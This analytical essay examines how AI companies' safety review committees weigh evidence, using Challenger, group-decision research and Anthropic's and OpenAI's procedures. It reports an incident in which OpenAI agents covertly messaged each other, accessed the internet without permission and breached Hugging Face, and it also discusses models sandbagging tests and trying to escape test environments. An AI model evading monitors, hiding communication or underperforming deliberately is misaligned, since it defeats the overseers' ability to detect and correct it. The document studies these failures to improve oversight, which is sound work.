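The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers, urged by NASA, reversed their recommendation against launching Challenger in order to accommodate a major customer. During a break in the teleconference with NASA, a senior manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and only managers took part in the final decision. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

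The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after studying NASA's records and interviewing participants. She argued that the managers had followed the rules rather than knowingly broken them to stay on schedule. Each time O-rings came back damaged, engineers at Thiokol and NASA analyzed the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and formally accepted the risk. Vaughan called this gradual process the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986, anyone who wanted to stop a launch over the O-rings had to overturn years of written approvals, and in NASA's engineering culture, they needed numbers to do it. Boisjoly believed that cold made the seals worse but could not say by how much. NASA's managers routinely questioned weak arguments, and one of them said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

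The two explanations imply different remedies. If pressure caused the decision, protecting the engineers from their managers might have prevented it. If Vaughan is right, a committee under no pressure might still have approved the launch, because it would have applied the same standard of proof. The two explanations are compatible. Under the rules, the engineers' warning looked unproven, and the managers had the authority to decide what to do about it. Pressure probably explains more of the managers' decision, since the engineers who knew the seals best had not changed their minds. The senior officials who gave the final approval never learned that Thiokol had at first advised against launching.

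Testimony and documents let researchers follow this decision almost minute by minute, which no statistical study of committees allows. But people study the Challenger teleconference because it ended in disaster. To learn how often such meetings go wrong, they would also need to study the launches that went ahead safely over engineers' objections and the ones that managers postponed for no good reason. Studying only disasters is like plotting only the flights with damage. If the risk of disaster was 13 percent, the same decision would have turned out well 87 percent of the time, and few people would then have heard of the teleconference.

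The case also does not show that one person would have judged better than a group, since the engineers' original advice came from a group too. The main change between the first recommendation and the second was who took part in the decision.

Reviewers at an AI company are in some ways closer to Thiokol's engineers than to the FDA's advisers. They work for an organization that wants to go ahead, and their managers can overrule them. Thiokol had a separate customer, NASA, that could have refused to launch, whereas an AI company's leaders both employ the reviewers and decide on the release. Vaughan's account applies too, because each time a company releases a model with a known flaw and sees no visible harm, it becomes easier to accept the same flaw again.

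A committee reviewing AI models could easily repeat the mistake with the data. Suppose a model ran four times with internet access and 19 times without, and tried to escape its test environment in all four runs with access and in three of the others. It tried every time it had access and about one time in six when it did not. A committee that received only a list of the seven incidents would see four with access and three without, and could conclude that access made little difference. Discussion among its members would not reveal the pattern without data on the runs in which the model did not try to escape.

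## How review bodies at AI companies are built and how they have worked

FDA advisers vote in public, and the investigators of the Challenger disaster could question the people who had argued about the launch. AI companies reveal much less about how their reviewers reach a conclusion. But Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules their reviewers work under, and OpenAI has published a detailed account of how warnings moved through the company before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

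### Anthropic: experts draft, two officers decide

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other employees comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps oversee the company.

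Because the comments are attached, the two officers can read an objection even if the people who wrote the draft rejected it. Commenters can also put private evidence in writing, instead of having to remember it and find a moment to mention it in a meeting. However, they read a draft that already contains a conclusion. In the hidden-profile experiments, people who had settled on an answer tended to discount later evidence against it, and people who start from someone else's answer may do the same. If ten commenters accept the draft's estimate of a risk, the chief executive has one estimate and ten people who did not object to it, which is much weaker evidence than 11 separate estimates.

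The policy's rules on procedure give the decision to two officers without specifying what happens if they disagree, which could greatly affect which models are released. Suppose each officer wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless models and misses 30 percent of dangerous ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If either can stop a release, they stop 19 percent of harmless models and release 9 percent of dangerous ones. If a release goes ahead unless both object, they stop only 1 percent of harmless models but release 51 percent of dangerous ones. In practice, both officers read the same report and comments, so their mistakes are probably correlated and the results of the two rules would differ less.

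Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports to model releases, so it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. For a model that only its staff use, the deadline is 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so outsiders may read the analysis after employees have started using the model. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether its decisions about these models still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. Few rules at AI companies require reviewers to revisit their judgments like this, although the two officers who made the decisions also approve the report that reassesses them.

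### When outsiders check Anthropic's work

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to ask for a review of any Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers.

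Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working for AI companies. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment publicly. The two officers have usually made their decision by then, so outside comments often come too late to inform it, though they can influence the next decision or embarrass the company into reversing this one. Anthropic hopes to finish outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

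Anthropic may also divide a report among several outside reviewers by expertise, as long as each part has a reviewer. This uses specialists well, but it recreates the conditions of the student-president experiment, in which nobody had all the facts. A cybersecurity reviewer might learn that a model can sometimes escape its test environment, and an alignment reviewer might learn that it sometimes conceals what it is doing. Each could find the risk in their own part tolerable even if someone who had read both parts might not.

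Inside the company, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Someone who knows of a test result left out of the report could notice the omission. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients. That choice is important because the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases and interprets the policy, also receives complaints about breaches of it. If a complaint concerns that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

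### OpenAI: a group that advises

OpenAI's internal committee is the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff run automated tests on every covered model and send the group a report on the model's capabilities. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests or recommends stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse.

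The order of the tests affects what evidence the group sees. Every member can read the automated results, while deep dives are more likely to turn up things that only a specialist would know. If the automated scores stay below warning levels set in advance, the group may decide that no further action is necessary. A model that deliberately underperformed on the automated tests could avoid the deeper ones that might expose it. The group can still investigate further, and its members must consider how sound the tests were. But they would need some reason to doubt a reassuring result, and the person with that reason may not take part in the discussion.

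OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which it can renew. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so the group has no voting rule like those compared earlier. Members advise the chair, and the group advises an executive, so a member's finding has to get through both steps to affect the outcome. The group must give leadership the reasons for its recommendation, which helps, but OpenAI's rules do not require it to pass on dissenting views. Under Anthropic's rules, staff objections accompany the report.

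Short terms could help or hurt a committee's judgment. New members have not approved earlier versions of a model and may notice changes that longer-serving colleagues overlook. But temporary members of FDA committees were more likely than regular ones to take account of how others had voted. Members who hope for another term also have some reason not to annoy the executives who would reappoint them, though this may not change what they recommend.

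Under the framework, leadership can act without the group's advice, so the group cannot block a decision by withholding it. Its members must also try to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures possible. This requirement is a reasonable way to avoid needless restrictions, but a reviewer who is unsure how much protection a model needs may read it as a reason to ask for less.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
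|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | The company's subject experts | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses them |
| Who else contributes before the decision | Internal commenters and usually some trusted outsiders | Outside experts, if the group asks for them |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person |
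| What the board does | Usually learns of the decision afterward | Can review the decision and reverse it |

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Earlier reviews give a committee more chances to catch a danger while it is still easy to change course. But its members may also end up approving the same model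 several times, which could make each later objection harder, as Vaughan argued happened with the shuttle's O-rings.

### Two standards of harm, and other companies' models

The Safety Advisory Group also contributes to decisions under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law. This framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The older framework's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two advisers who agree on the facts about a model could therefore disagree about whether its risk is severe if they have different documents in mind.

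The legal document usefully requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. For example, a reviewer who believes a model is safe because it cannot reach the internet would have to say so. If someone later gives the model internet access, others can see that the old approval no longer applies.

Both companies also allow reviewers to consider what competitors are doing. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The company may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. At Anthropic,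 the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors is a major part of the case for going ahead.

A competitor's release can change how much risk a company adds by releasing its own model, though it does not make that model less dangerous. But several companies can reason this way in turn. If the first dangerous model creates a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe and each similar model adds half a percentage point, four more companies could each decide that their own contribution was small and together double the risk to 4 percent. Anthropic's additional approvals make it harder to use this argument casually, but they make the calculation more accurate only if the board or the trust knows something that the two officers do not.

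### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Reviewers depend on the staff who gather the evidence, and in 2026 OpenAI reorganized many of them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. The Next Web added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

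The disagreement is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems about five months after joining from Anthropic.

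The Next Web raised the concern that no single team now had the whole picture, but it also gave two reasons the change might help: a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner. Research on hidden profiles suggests that both could be true, since spreading the work among specialists could produce better private evidence while making it less likely that anyone combines it. Much would depend on how well Jain and the advisory group combine the findings.

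The reorganization came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and shortly before OpenAI slowed work on Astra. The slowdown is some evidence that the company could still act on an alarming finding under the new arrangement. But OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the work, so outsiders could not tell whether the advisory group had pressed for it, an executive had acted alone or the specialists had raised the concern themselves.

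### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face incident show in more detail how the company handled evidence. During training runs in May 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other on an internal software service. Some also found ways to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how different people at the company saw parts of what followed.

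| Date | Who learned something | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | – |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using a message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 and 6 | Leaders of the incident response | Someone or something had taken control of the software service at administrator level | Oversaw repairs, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
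| July 19 and 20 | Security staff | Agents had misused credentials, and the activity was linked to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Repairing the service incidentally erased the board, but by July 8 agents had built another and regained access to the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", and the technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

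The decision to resume testing looks partly like the result of a hidden profile. The leaders who made repairs in July had strong evidence of a compromised service, which could have been an ordinary security fault that engineers knew how to fix. Colleagues had evidence that agents had been cooperating and getting around restrictions for weeks, but it had not reached the leaders. If it had, they would have had more reason to expect the agents to try again after the repairs.

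A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could have mattered. Suppose the leaders started with a 10 percent probability that the agents would break out if testing resumed. If the compromised service had a likelihood ratio of 3, their estimate should have risen to 25 percent. A ratio of 3 for the observation in May would have raised it to 50 percent. The June finding came from the same series of events as the compromise in July, so it should count for less. A ratio of 1.5 for that finding would have raised the estimate to 60 percent. A leader might accept a 25 percent risk after making repairs, but probably not a 60 percent one.

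But in a true hidden profile, nobody alone has enough evidence to see that the favored option is wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the responders on June 27 knew the agents had a message board and were moving through the network, but decided the test could continue. If this evidence did not alarm the responders, passing it on to the leaders in July might not have changed the leaders' decision either, although they had further evidence by then and the combination might have worried them more. The June decision seems to have been a mistake in weighing evidence, which better sharing alone would not have prevented.

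People can easily judge those responders too harshly in hindsight. If only one in 100 similar alerts comes before a serious breach, stopping a test after each one would cause 99 unnecessary interruptions for every breach it prevented. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many such alerts the on-call staff had handled and how many were harmless.

### Warnings that reached executives

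Other evidence suggests that senior people had heard a relevant warning and did not act on it. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of AI companies, reproduces part of a New York Times investigation from September 2026. According to the excerpt, two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, which had seen messages, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

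If this account is right, the problem was more like the pressure Boisjoly described at Thiokol than a failure to share information. The employees had told the people in charge, who gave more weight to the schedule. But the emails were about a weakness in monitoring, not the agents' message board, so the executives could have read them without knowing that any model was misbehaving.

Constantin reports a different reason from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Both explanations could be true, since people who think a model is weak will see less reason to delay a test in order to monitor it. Review bodies are meant to catch mistakes like this underestimate.

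The incident is nevertheless weak evidence about how well the Safety Advisory Group judges risk. The model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and security responders and executives made the known decisions. The incident shows more about how evidence can be lost or weakened before a committee considers it. A committee that receives only a summary of a repaired security fault will probably approve the next test, however well its members reason.

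OpenAI has since changed how it collects such evidence. In September it disclosed six more safety incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also requires new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which uses about 20 percent more computation and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Such alerts could have made a large difference after July 8, when agents were active for 11 days before OpenAI began the investigation that exposed them. They would have helped less on June 27, when an alert did reach people and they decided to let the test continue.

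### What outside assessors may see

Outside reviewers can notice things that a company's staff have come to accept, but the company often decides where they may look. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, to examine how its models had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis covered only July 7 to July 13, at OpenAI's request. This period suited a study of how the agents carried out the attack, but it excluded earlier decisions by the team that saw warning signs in May, the responders who let the test continue in June, and the leaders who handled the compromised service on July 5 and 6. The public knows about those decisions mainly from OpenAI and from employees who talked to reporters.

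In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The company announced the first stage on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. As embedded assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when assessors can publish their findings.

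The assessors had less access than some researchers had expected. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo said it could speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance. Its assessors would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacted them. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

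These limits matter because outsiders often do not know what to ask for. Von Arx pointed out that employees help assessors find their blind spots. If an assessor had been at OpenAI in June 2026, the most useful person to meet might have been someone on the team that noticed the message board in May. The assessor could not have asked for that person by name without already knowing there was something to discuss. An employee who wanted to volunteer the information would have known that OpenAI would hear about the conversation.

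OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, a senior OpenAI employee, also said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that researchers use. A company has legitimate reasons to protect secrets. Direct access to a model does not show assessors what employees have already seen it do, though it may let them find dangers that no employee knows about.

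Outside evaluators have already influenced public debate. According to NPR, a November 2026 METR report on how Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models led some people in the field to call for new regulation. It is harder to tell whether outsiders also improve a company's own decisions, particularly when they publish after the company has decided.

### Why nobody can measure how accurate these committees are

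No AI company publishes the individual judgments of its review body's members, so outsiders cannot compare a committee's conclusion with the view of its average member or its best member, or with the average of all their views. OpenAI keeps records of the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. These records could show whether a recommendation was well argued, but showing whether discussion improved the members' judgment would also require estimates they made before meeting.

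Even if those estimates were published, researchers would need years to learn whether committees judge better than individuals. Suppose a committee is right about 84 percent of the time and an executive working alone is right about 70 percent of the time. If each judged a different set of models, researchers would need about 140 decisions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A company that reviewed ten models a year would take 14 years to collect the committee's 140 decisions. It would also have to find out which decisions had been right, which is rarely possible.

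By then the rules would probably have changed many times. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions were minor, but the May 2026 version changed the threshold for models that could help make new biological or chemical weapons. A model that fell below the threshold in April might have crossed it in June with the same abilities, so pooling decisions from different years would combine judgments made under different rules.

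Companies can more easily check whether they followed their own procedures. Anthropic commissions an outside review of this roughly once a year, and under its policy the review should focus on compliance rather than on whether the decisions turned out well. When Anthropic examined its own record in 2024, it found several problems, including a round of evaluations completed three days late. It judged that none of them had posed more than a minimal risk. Whether a company meets its deadlines does not show whether it judged a model correctly.

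Anthropic has also responded to uncertainty about whether its models could automate AI research by asking for evidence beyond subjective verdicts. It committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers of these reports can challenge particular steps in the argument, although they can't see how each reviewer would have judged the model alone.

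## Procedures that have been tested

AI companies cannot easily measure how accurate their own committees are, but they can use procedures that researchers have tested on other groups. These procedures set when members state their opinions, who has to disagree, or how the group collects facts.

### Estimating alone, then revising

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a procedure called Delphi in the 1950s. A coordinator asks experts for private estimates, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and asks them to revise, usually more than once. The experts never meet, so nobody can dominate the others. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early use, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest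 estimate was 100 times the lowest in the first round, but only about twice the lowest in the last. This shows that Delphi can produce agreement, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were more accurate than the first ones.

The nominal group technique adds a meeting. Members write down their ideas or estimates in silence, present them in turn, discuss them, and then vote or estimate again in private. The newer IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines features of both. Experts research a question, estimate privately, discuss how their estimates differ, and estimate privately again. A coordinator then averages the second estimates.

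*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews trials of the Delphi method. Delphi was more accurate than the average of forecasts people made separately in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It beat free discussion in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. However, most of the participants were students, and many studies used a simplified version in which people saw the others' numbers but not their reasons. Seeing the reasons seems to matter. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only the median, but their changes tended to be improvements.

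Delphi did badly in a study whose task was unusually close to a safety reviewer's. Gustafson, Shukla and colleagues (1973) asked people to estimate likelihood ratios, such as how many times more likely a person of a certain height is to be a man than a woman. Groups that estimated, talked and estimated again were the most accurate, while the Delphi groups, which exchanged written estimates without talking, were the least accurate.

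Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, asked 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of people's first estimates, while nominal groups improved little on that average. But no participant had private evidence, so the experiment could not test how well groups pool what their members separately know, which is the main reason for a review body to meet.

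Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried IDEA on 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, who predicted 14 future events and measurements there. Discussion improved both individual and group estimates. The study had no comparison group that discussed the questions freely, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from IDEA's structure.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a similar procedure to find out which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, so that they could test whether AI models can judge such proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four assigned to each. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers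 in the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would agree about half the time. Discussion seems to have helped only when researchers were confident. When they were, averaging the two partners' first scores gave 57 percent agreement, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement. But the 68 percent comes from about 60 comparisons, roughly half of them by one researcher, and an increase of nine points could easily be due to chance. The researchers could also agree and still be wrong about which proposal was better.

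In the recorded discussions, 17 percent of disagreements came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9 percent from one not knowing about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct such mistakes quickly. Another 23 percent came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21 percent from weighing a proposal's merits differently. A short conversation is less likely to settle these disagreements.

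### Averaging several small groups

A company could also ask several groups to judge the same question separately. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and afterward everyone answered alone again. The main analysis covers 280 groups with complete answers.

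One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers. But the average of four groups' answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers.

Discussion reduced the error that most people shared, which averaging cannot remove. It also made the groups differ more from each other, but averaging several groups cancels much of that. Suppose individuals' estimates of a building's height are 10 meters too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20 meters. Groups' agreed estimates are only 5 meters too high on average, with a standard deviation of 12 meters. The typical errors (root mean squares) are then:

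| What the researcher averages | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Five individuals | 13.4 meters |
| One group of five | 13.0 meters |
| 1,400 individuals | 10.0 meters |
| Four groups of five | 7.8 meters |

People's private answers after the discussion were even more useful. The average of revised answers from just five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers. A second try alone does not explain this, because on questions nobody had discussed, averages of second answers were less than 3 percent more accurate than averages of first answers. In a laboratory experiment with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers. The students reported that they mostly shared arguments instead of averaging their numbers.

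The result suggests that a funder could average the judgments of several grant panels, like the four that Pier and colleagues created. Each panel reached its own consensus, which is less of a problem for a funder that averages all four than for one that relies on a single panel. However, Navajas and colleagues used factual questions with easily checked answers, and they did not give members different evidence. Four groups of five would also require 20 reviewers, and the groups would be less independent if colleagues talked between meetings.

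### Real and assigned dissent

If everyone on a committee starts with the same wrong view, members may stop looking for evidence against it. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates in a hidden profile. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favorite almost never chose the right candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start succeeded more often, even when every member's favorite was wrong, and did best when someone already preferred the right candidate. Disagreement helped mainly because it made groups discuss the information more intensively.

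Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also found that groups shared too little information overall. This was a bigger problem in the discussions than members favoring facts they all already knew. The groups decided better than their members had before the discussion, but worse than people did in a version of the task without the usual problems of group discussion. Disagreement is not always enough to improve decisions, since in Stasser and Titus's original experiment, groups that started out divided did no better than groups that leaned the same way.

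A committee without real disagreement can ask someone to argue against its favored option as a devil's advocate. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate in groups of three drawn from 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred choice. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone playing the role.

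One likely reason is that sincere dissenters usually have evidence for their objections, while colleagues can dismiss a devil's advocate's arguments as part of the job. If a reviewer knows about an alarming test result, assigning someone else to argue against the release will not necessarily reveal it to the committee.

Even so, an assigned advocate can be better than none. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. But their members had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues caution that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found a similar tradeoff among business students analyzing a company's strategy. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations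 than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to keep working together. That would be a drawback for a standing committee that reviews one model after another.

### Known experts, and facts before opinions

Members can ask for private evidence more easily if they know who has it. In *Expert roles and information exchange during discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups of three students a fictional murder to solve. Each member had extra clues about a particular suspect. When the whole group knew who had extra clues about which suspect, members discussed more of those clues and more often identified the murderer. Telling members only about their own expertise did not help.

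Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups with known experts were also more likely to include a private fact in their written record after someone mentioned it. Colleagues may trust a fact they cannot confirm if it comes from a known expert. This trust helps when the expert is right, but it doesn't correct mistakes like those in Lightle and colleagues' experiment, in which people misremembered facts that nobody else had read.

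A chair can also ask members to go through the evidence before anyone states a preference. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) tried this with groups of three and six students who were choosing a student president. Across all groups, discussions included 46 percent of the facts that every member knew but only 18 percent of the private ones. The instruction made groups discuss more facts, but most of the additional ones were facts that everyone already knew. Asking each member for findings that the others lack may therefore work better. Li and colleagues' experiments with language models are consistent with this, since making each model reveal all its information worked much better than telling models to share.

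Group members can make better use of the facts they hear if they wait to share their opinions. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and were less likely to find the best option.

In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan used preliminary tests to select techniques and combined them into one procedure. Forty-four groups of four undergraduates acted as the managers of a fictional Hollywood studio, some with the procedure and some without it, and another 52 students worked alone. Groups that used the procedure shared more private information and made better decisions than the other groups, and they also did better than individuals. Some private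 facts mattered more than others, so a committee that counts how many findings its members share could still miss the decisive one.

### Advice to a single decision-maker

When a committee only advises, its accuracy helps only if the executive listens. Psychologists study this with judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. They measure how far the participant moves toward the advice:

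weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an executive puts a risk at 10 percent, the committee puts it at 50 percent, and the executive settles on 22 percent. The executive has moved 12 of the 40 percentage points toward the committee's estimate, so the advice has a weight of 30 percent.

If the adviser and the participant are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight to give the advice is 50 percent. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found that people typically moved their estimates only 20 to 30 percent of the way toward the advice. A meta-analysis by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found a higher average of roughly 40 percent. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, showed that these averages can mislead, because people often keep their own estimate unchanged and at other times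 move a long way.

Discounting advice does much more harm when it comes from several people. In the table, the executive and all advisers are assumed to make independent errors with a typical size of 1.

| Advice | Executive's error at a 30% weight | Executive's error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser's estimate | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of five advisers' estimates | 0.71 | 0.41 |

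An executive who gives too little weight to a single adviser loses little accuracy. With five advisers, the best weight for their combined advice is 83 percent, and an executive who gives it only 30 percent loses most of the accuracy they could add. In practice the best weight is lower, because advisers share errors and the executive may have read the same reports.

Research suggests several ways to reduce the discount. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give more weight to advisers with good records, and Gino and Moore (2007) found that they give more weight to advice on difficult questions. Gino (2008) found that people also follow advice more when they have paid for it, even if it is no better than free advice. A company would want its executive to give a committee's advice more weight because the committee has a good record, but not because its consultants were expensive.

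Hearing advice before forming an opinion can also help. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Some participants did not know which food they were judging, so they could not form their own opinion first. They were more accurate, though less confident, than participants who knew the food. An executive who waits for the committee's report before forming a view might benefit in the same way, but would find it harder to notice when the whole committee was wrong.

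*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found in four studies that people with more power discounted advice more, partly because they were more confident. One study surveyed working professionals and asked their coworkers how well they took advice. In an experiment that varied how powerful participants felt, those who felt more powerful also made less accurate final judgments.

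### AI models as extra reviewers

A company could add AI models to its committee as reviewers that make their own judgments, whereas in Córdova and colleagues' experiment a model helped people share what they knew. A model can read every report, and fear of displeasing a manager doesn't affect its judgments. But it is useful as a reviewer only if its judgments are good and it does not repeat other reviewers' mistakes.

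TASTE tested the first condition. Models had to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the experts' preferences 60 percent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that people would match them 77 percent of the time. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's estimated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

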